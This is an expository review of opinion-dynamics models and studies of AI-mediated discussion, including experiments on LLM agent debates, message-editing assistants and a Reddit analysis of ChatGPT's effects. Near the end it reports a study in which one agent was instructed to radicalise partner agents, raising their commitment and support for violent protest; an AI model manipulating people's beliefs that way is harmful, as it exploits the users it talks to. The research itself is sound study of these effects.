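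Suppose Anna's opinion is 0.3 and Carla's is 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a confidence bound of 0.32, they are too far apart to influence each other. If an editor pulls messages towards 0.5 with m = 0.7, Carla's opinion looks like 0.64, which is still too far from Anna's, so neither changes their opinion. With m = 0.5, it looks like 0.6, which is close enough to influence Anna. Anna's edited messages influence Carla in the same way, and the two eventually agree at 0.5. The threshold between these two outcomes is m = 0.6.

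An editor that exaggerates opinions can have the opposite effect. If Anna is at 0.35 and Carla at 0.65, they can influence each other directly. If the editor makes each opinion look 20% further from neutral, Carla's arrives as 0.68, and Anna ignores it because it is too far from her own. The two could have agreed, but they don't because each sees the other as more extreme than she is.

Experiments favour the Friedkin–Johnsen model for small groups. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) reports that experiments have validated it in small and medium-sized groups. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites the view of Noah Friedkin and Francesco Bullo that no other framework has gone through a consistent series of experiments with people. That view partly reflects what researchers have chosen to test, and Friedkin helped to create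 the model. But the experiments by Takács and colleagues also support weighted averaging over a sharp cut-off.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model therefore seems to better describe how people respond to the edited messages they read. But it doesn't explain how people choose whose messages to read, which an AI editor could also affect.

### Suggestions that change who stays together

Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, tested this with 557 US residents in 60 online sessions. Participants in each session discussed the political topic that divided them most evenly. They talked in groups of three or four for four three-minute rounds, and after each round they could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

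The researchers randomly assigned 20 sessions to each of three conditions:

- no AI help
- individual help, in which GPT-4o suggested messages that firmly defended the participant's own position, even if this was divisive
- relational help, in which GPT-4o also knew the other members' positions and suggested messages that acknowledged their points and looked for common ground.

They measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group. With relational help, it fell by 0.135 on a scale from −1 to 1, a trend significantly different from the one without AI. Individual help made no significant difference to this measure, but the average distance between groups' opinions grew almost three times as fast with individual help as with none.

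These changes came almost entirely from people moving between groups, since only 6.4% of participants changed their position at any point. A study that only compared opinions before and after would have missed most of the effect. The network model of Tsirtsis and colleagues would also miss this effect because the model keeps everyone's connections fixed.

About a quarter of participants with relational help never sent a suggested message, and AI wrote 37% of the messages in that condition. But people who relied on AI more also sent more messages, so its style could dominate a conversation. Even the messages that participants wrote themselves were more positive than those in the sessions without AI.

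Huq and colleagues think positive conversations kept people with different opinions together. Groups that exchanged many positive messages tended to become more diverse in the next round. But the researchers randomised the type of help, not the tone of the conversation, so something else about those groups could explain the link.

Relational help both gave the model information about other people and told it to be cooperative, while individual help told it to avoid compromise. The experiment therefore cannot show whether knowing the group's opinions mattered or whether any polite assistant would have had the same effect. It also does not show that ordinary personalisation drives groups apart, because most assistants have no instruction to be divisive.

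In a later experiment, 154 people in 20 sessions saw written advice to be cooperative instead of AI suggestions. Their messages became slightly more positive, but segregation did not fall. This suggests that ready-to-send wording matters. However, the researchers ran these sessions about nine months after the others and did not randomly assign people to them.

The effect could matter in the partisan confidence model if it lasted beyond a half-hour session. If relational help raised outsiders' largest share of influence from 11% to 20%, a group's bubble number would fall from 8 to 4, which is too low for the model's guarantee to apply. Individual help could have the opposite effect without changing anyone's opinion directly.

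### Did ChatGPT divide political discussion on Reddit?

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with the three months after, using the same months a year earlier to allow for seasonal changes. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by counting phrases that Democrats and Republicans had used in Congress.

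Relative to the previous year, comments by liberal-leaning users became 0.003 more liberal after the release, and comments by conservative-leaning users became about 0.003 more conservative. Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT increased ideological polarisation, by which they mean the gap between what the two groups wrote. They acknowledge that the wider gap does not show a change in what people believed.

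The conclusion looks much weaker when the two years are separated. The table shows the average score the estimates imply for each group, relative to autumn 2021. Positive numbers are more conservative.

| Period | Liberal-leaning users | Conservative-leaning users |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021 to February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September to November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
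| December 2022 to February 2023, after the release | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

Neither group's comments changed much after ChatGPT's release. The difference comes from the previous winter, when both groups appeared to become more moderate.

That earlier change may result from how the researchers classified users. They labelled people liberal or conservative from their comments between June and November 2021. As in the experiment by Eder and colleagues, unusual scores tend to be followed by milder ones, so both groups would look more moderate from December 2021 onwards even if their politics stayed the same. Subtracting that apparent moderation from the small changes a year later makes it look as if ChatGPT drove people apart.

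Two other results support this explanation. The apparent effect was nearly four times as large among less active users. Wang and colleagues attribute this to heavier use of ChatGPT, but these users' classifications are also the least reliable because they are based on only a few comments. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out six months earlier, they found an effect of similar size in the opposite direction, although a sound comparison should have found almost none.

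The study also reports that AI-assisted replies moved towards the position of the message they were answering. This would be a different kind of mirroring, in which the assistant reflects the person its user is replying to. It would reinforce opinions when the two people agree and soften them when they disagree.

But the researchers could not observe who had used AI. They relied on a detector that gave the average comment a 29% chance of being human, even though ChatGPT did not exist during three of the four periods. Many of the supposedly AI-assisted replies must therefore have been written by humans. Counting phrases also cannot distinguish agreement from criticism, since a reply attacking "voter ID laws" still contains a phrase that Republicans use more often.

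The fall in hostility is more convincing. It appeared in the year of ChatGPT's release but not the year before, and the way the researchers classified users' politics should not have produced it. The fall was small, about 3% of the standard deviation between comments. Hostility also fell in comments that the detector classified as human, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that polite AI-assisted comments had changed the tone of the forum. However, the US midterm elections took place three weeks before the release, and 2021 had no comparable national election. The end of the campaign, rather than ChatGPT, may have made people less hostile.

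## Groups made up of language models

In most of the models so far, researchers choose a rule for how people influence each other, and that choice largely determines the prediction. Instead of choosing a rule, some researchers give many copies of a language model, called agents, different opinions, let them argue, and record how the opinions change.

Other researchers study such groups because assistants have begun to talk to each other. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of social platforms where every participant is a language model.

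### A debate about the ship of Theseus

In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has gradually replaced every part. They chose this puzzle because it has no factual answer that a model could have learned. Each agent held one of seven opinions, from strong disagreement to strong agreement with a statement. In each exchange, one agent argued for its opinion and another accepted, rejected or ignored the argument, changing its own opinion by at most one step. The researchers did not tell agents when to accept an argument. They ran the debates with two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

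When opinions started evenly spread, the agents converged on agreement with the statement, whether the statement was that the ship is the same or that it is not. The agents therefore tended to agree with whatever statement they were discussing, rather than sharing a view about ships.

The researchers calculated how often a listener moved towards a speaker for every pair of opinions. If agents had a confidence bound of two steps, listeners would often accept opinions up to two steps from their own and never any further away. Neither model showed this pattern. Mistral agents were more likely to accept an argument the more strongly the speaker agreed with the statement, whatever the listener's own opinion. Llama agents accepted almost everything, and even those that agreed with the statement accepted every argument from speakers who strongly disagreed with it.

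The published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), concludes that the agents showed "neither bounded confidence nor indiscriminate agreement". This describes Mistral's agents well, since they resisted speakers who disagreed with the statement, but Llama's agents came much closer to indiscriminate agreement.

### How well do the classical models fit?

Probine and colleagues fitted eight classical models to discussions among 30 agents about climate change, vaccines and gun control. The agents used Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 or Gemma 3, and saw posts only from their neighbours in a network. The most complete model was

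x_i(t+1) = p·x_i(t) + q·n_i(t) + λ·x_i(0) + β·b

Here n_i is the average opinion of agent i's neighbours, with extra weight for similar opinions, and b is a single opinion towards which every agent drifts. The weights p, q, λ and β add up to 1. Without the last term and the extra weight for similarity, this is the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The last term has the same effect as the unseen neighbour that an AI editor adds to a network.

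The researchers tested each model on discussions they had not used for fitting. The Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted no better than DeGroot averaging, so attachment to first opinions explained very little. Adding the drift towards b cut the error in predicting the average opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama and by 56% to 66% for Qwen. It also helped for Gemma, except on climate change. In several cases, a model that left out the neighbours predicted best.

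The fitted value of b was between 0.35 and 0.85 on the −1 to 1 scale, always on the side in favour, and its weight β was between 0.17 and 0.37. The neighbours' weight q ranged from 0.004 to 0.17. With the values fitted for Llama on gun control, a group in which every agent starts at −0.5 would cross neutral in the second step and settle at about 0.69, whereas averaging within the group alone would leave it at −0.5.

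The drift may be partly due to the prompts or the software that converted posts into numbers. Accounting for it also did little to improve predictions of how widely opinions were spread, which matters more for studying polarisation than the average opinion does.

In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) included bounded confidence among the candidate models. They gave ten agents short personas, such as a rural mechanic sceptical of electric cars, and had them discuss electric-car subsidies over 20 rounds. Every agent heard every statement and answered six survey questions after each round. In a control condition, the agents answered the same questions 20 times without discussion.

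The table shows the standard deviation of opinions at the end, on the −1 to 1 scale. It was 0.47 at the start.

| Language model | With discussion | Without discussion | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | Pull towards the ends of the scale |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | Pull towards one shared opinion |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
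| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | Undecided |

Bounded confidence was not the best model for any of the six language models, although the leading candidates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were too close to tell apart. The quality of the fit varied. Starting from the initial opinions alone, the best model for GPT-5.6 Sol had a typical error of 0.12, compared with 0.38 when assuming that nobody would change. For GPT-4.1 the errors were 0.20 and 0.26, a much smaller improvement. The best-fitting model also changed for some language models when the researchers changed the topic or doubled the group size.

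Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as much in the control condition, where they heard no other agents, as they did in discussion, so their convergence is not evidence that they persuaded one another. The opinions of GPT-4.1 agents drifted apart when the agents were left alone, and discussion kept them closer together.

Discussion mattered more when the personas were firmly committed to a side. All the Claude Opus 5 agents with these personas stayed on their assigned side without discussion, but only 60% did with it. GPT-4.1's committed supporters moved from 0.67 to 0.91 on average with discussion, beyond the most extreme starting opinion. Opinions in this group ended even further apart without discussion, so the shift isn't clear evidence that like-minded agents reinforced each other's views.

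### Separating influence from bias

A method by Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, estimates how much of a change comes from the other speaker. They had pairs of agents discuss 12 statements for five rounds, with opinions from −2 to 2, and asked about each statement in both its normal and its negated form. Leaving out random variation and the fading of each effect over time, the expected change in agent i's opinion is

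A(x_j − x_i) + T(b − x_i) + G(2 − x_i) + F(x_first − x_i)

A measures the influence of the other agent, j. T measures the pull towards b, the language model's default opinion on the topic. G measures the pull towards agreeing with any statement. F measures the pull towards the first opinion voiced and applies only to the agent that spoke second.

Negating the statement separates T from G, because the default opinion changes sign but the tendency to agree with the statement does not. Suppose two neutral agents talk, and each moves up by 0.6 when the statement is "Climate change is an important issue" and down by 0.2 when it is "Climate change is not an important issue". Then T is 0.4 and G is 0.2. Neither agent has influenced the other, since their opinions never differed.

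The pull of the topic explained more of the opinion changes than any other single factor in all six language models. Influence from the other agent usually came second, but its estimated effect tended to be larger than the topic's in the two more capable models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, which also changed their opinions least. The pull towards agreement was strong in Llama and reversed in Qwen. The first opinion stated was a weak predictor of the changes, and most models moved slightly away from it.

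Brockers and colleagues also trained Mixtral, another of the six, on Telegram messages with different views on climate change. Its default opinion moved towards the views in the messages, which suggests that these defaults come from training and that a developer could change them.

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) returned to the ship of Theseus in *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates*, using networks of 100 agents and varying how likely similar agents were to be connected. They found that when two agents disagree, they are more likely to move towards endorsing the statement than towards rejecting it, which the paper calls agreement drift. This differs from sycophancy because the direction depends on the statement, not on the other speaker's opinion.

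In groups that began evenly divided, agreement drift moved every agent to the agreeing side unless the two camps had practically no contact. When the camps had no contact at all, the groups stayed polarised. When 90% of agents began by strongly disagreeing, that view remained dominant because few of them met an agent who agreed.

These debates used only the statement that the ship is the same, so their results could reflect either a tendency to agree or a default opinion about the ship. The 2025 debates used both statements, and their results are better explained by a tendency to agree. Under the 2026 rules, an agent also moved away from any speaker whose argument it rejected, so the researchers had built in some of the repulsion that can produce polarisation.

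### Do language models stop listening at a distance?

Most of the evidence suggests that language models have no distance threshold beyond which opinions stop influencing them. The acceptance rates in the ship debates show no cut-off, and bounded confidence performed worse than other models in the electric-car discussions. Probine and colleagues tested a gradual version, in which influence fades with distance, and it hardly improved their predictions.

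The agents in each group are copies of one model, so differences between their bounds are also less likely to hide individual cut-offs than they are among people.

There is some evidence on the other side. Probine and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ju and others in which the Hegselmann–Krause model described single steps of opinion change well. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models to groups that mixed different language models and reported that influence depended partly on how close opinions were, though neither of the fitted models has a cut-off. Brockers and colleagues assumed that influence grows in proportion to distance and left a threshold for future work.

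Distance between opinions matters more when agents can choose whom to hear. In another condition, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues let each agent name the others it took seriously, based only on what those agents had written, and then showed it statements from only the agents it had named. The agents that GPT-4.1 dropped were on average 0.49 further from its own opinion than those it kept. The final spread of opinions was 0.44, compared with 0.34 when every agent heard all the others. Claude Sonnet 5 was also selective, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 showed almost no preference for similar views.

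For GPT-4.1, something like a confidence bound affects whom an agent listens to, and the same may be true of people. But an average difference doesn't show that there is a sharp limit. When all agents started at neutral, choosing whom to hear produced no polarisation.

### Can these simulations forecast human opinion?

Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for simulation in *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*. They let 1,000 agents, mainly using GPT-3.5, discuss American politics and decide whether to keep talking to each partner. At the start, 40% were neutral, the largest group. By the end, only 0.4% were neutral on gun control and 5.1% on abortion, and the rest had moved to the left or right. Agents with similar opinions gathered together without being told to.

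When Piao and colleagues replaced the chosen contacts with random or fixed ones, one camp dominated, much as Baumann and colleagues' model predicts for random contacts. A simulation that reproduces a known mechanism without an explicit rule for it could help researchers decide which experiments to run on people.

But the agents leaned left at first, unlike the American public. The camps became balanced only after the researchers made agents check their answers for consistency and rewrite any inconsistent ones. The correction was reasonable, but a match that appears after a correction is weaker evidence than a forecast. Agents also sometimes became more extreme after hearing from opponents, which Takács and colleagues did not find in people. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that the quantitative match with human behaviour still needs validation.

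*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) directly compares groups of people with groups of language models. The researchers put US residents in groups of four and gave each group one of 107 controversial topics. After removing incomplete and off-topic sessions, they had data from 2,788 people in 697 groups. Each person talked to the other three in turn and privately rated their opinion before and after. The researchers then gave language models each participant's demographic details, initial opinion and reasons, and first public post, and had these "digital twins" continue the discussion.

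The simulated groups converged much more strongly than the human ones. Training three small models on what participants had written reduced this excess convergence, even for groups and topics not in the training data, but the simulated opinion changes still differed from the human ones. The conversations lasted under half an hour and took place in groups of four, so even a perfect match would not show that a simulation could forecast months of opinion change in a town.

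*Beyond Static Responses* (2025) describes debates that mixed humans with agents using GPT-4 and Llama 2. Humans were six times more likely than the agents to influence another human's opinion, and the agents changed their views more often than the humans did.

A simulation that uses copies of one language model also has too little variety. Giving each copy a persona in its prompt may not reproduce the differences in open-mindedness that strongly affected the results of Lorenz's simulations. The choice of language model can matter as much as any feature of the population. A researcher simulating the nuclear-station debate might find that disagreement lasts when the simulation uses GPT-4.1 but nearly disappears when it uses GPT-5.6 Sol. The researcher could not tell from the simulations alone which result was closer to what would happen in the real town.

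Current simulations are therefore useful for suggesting hypotheses, but they cannot yet forecast how a human population will divide. A forecast would be more credible if simulations with several different language models produced it, if a control run without discussion gave a different result, and if the researchers published it before measuring human opinions.

### Assistants that talk to each other

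When the participants of interest are language models, a simulation can study them directly instead of using them as stand-ins for people. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) paired an agent instructed to make its partner more extreme with agents based on 3,309 respondents to an American survey. Both sides used Llama 3.1 8B and talked for 30 turns.

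The partners rated the targeted belief as more important and said they would give it more money and time. They also expressed slightly more support for violent protest than partners who had a neutral conversation. The effects were larger when the influencer reinforced a belief the partner already considered important than when it promoted an unimportant one. Related beliefs strengthened too. Most of the increase came early in the conversation, and the effect then levelled off or partly reversed, unlike the steady build-up in the simplest models of reinforcement.

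An assistant that has a profile of its user's beliefs could be vulnerable in the same way, but this experiment used a small model and a deliberate manipulator. Ordinary assistants might instead drift towards their shared default position. Suppose two people who oppose gun control, at −0.5 and −0.1, each send an assistant to discuss it on their behalf. With the parameters that Probine and colleagues fitted for Llama, both assistants would end up in favour of gun control, at about 0.7.
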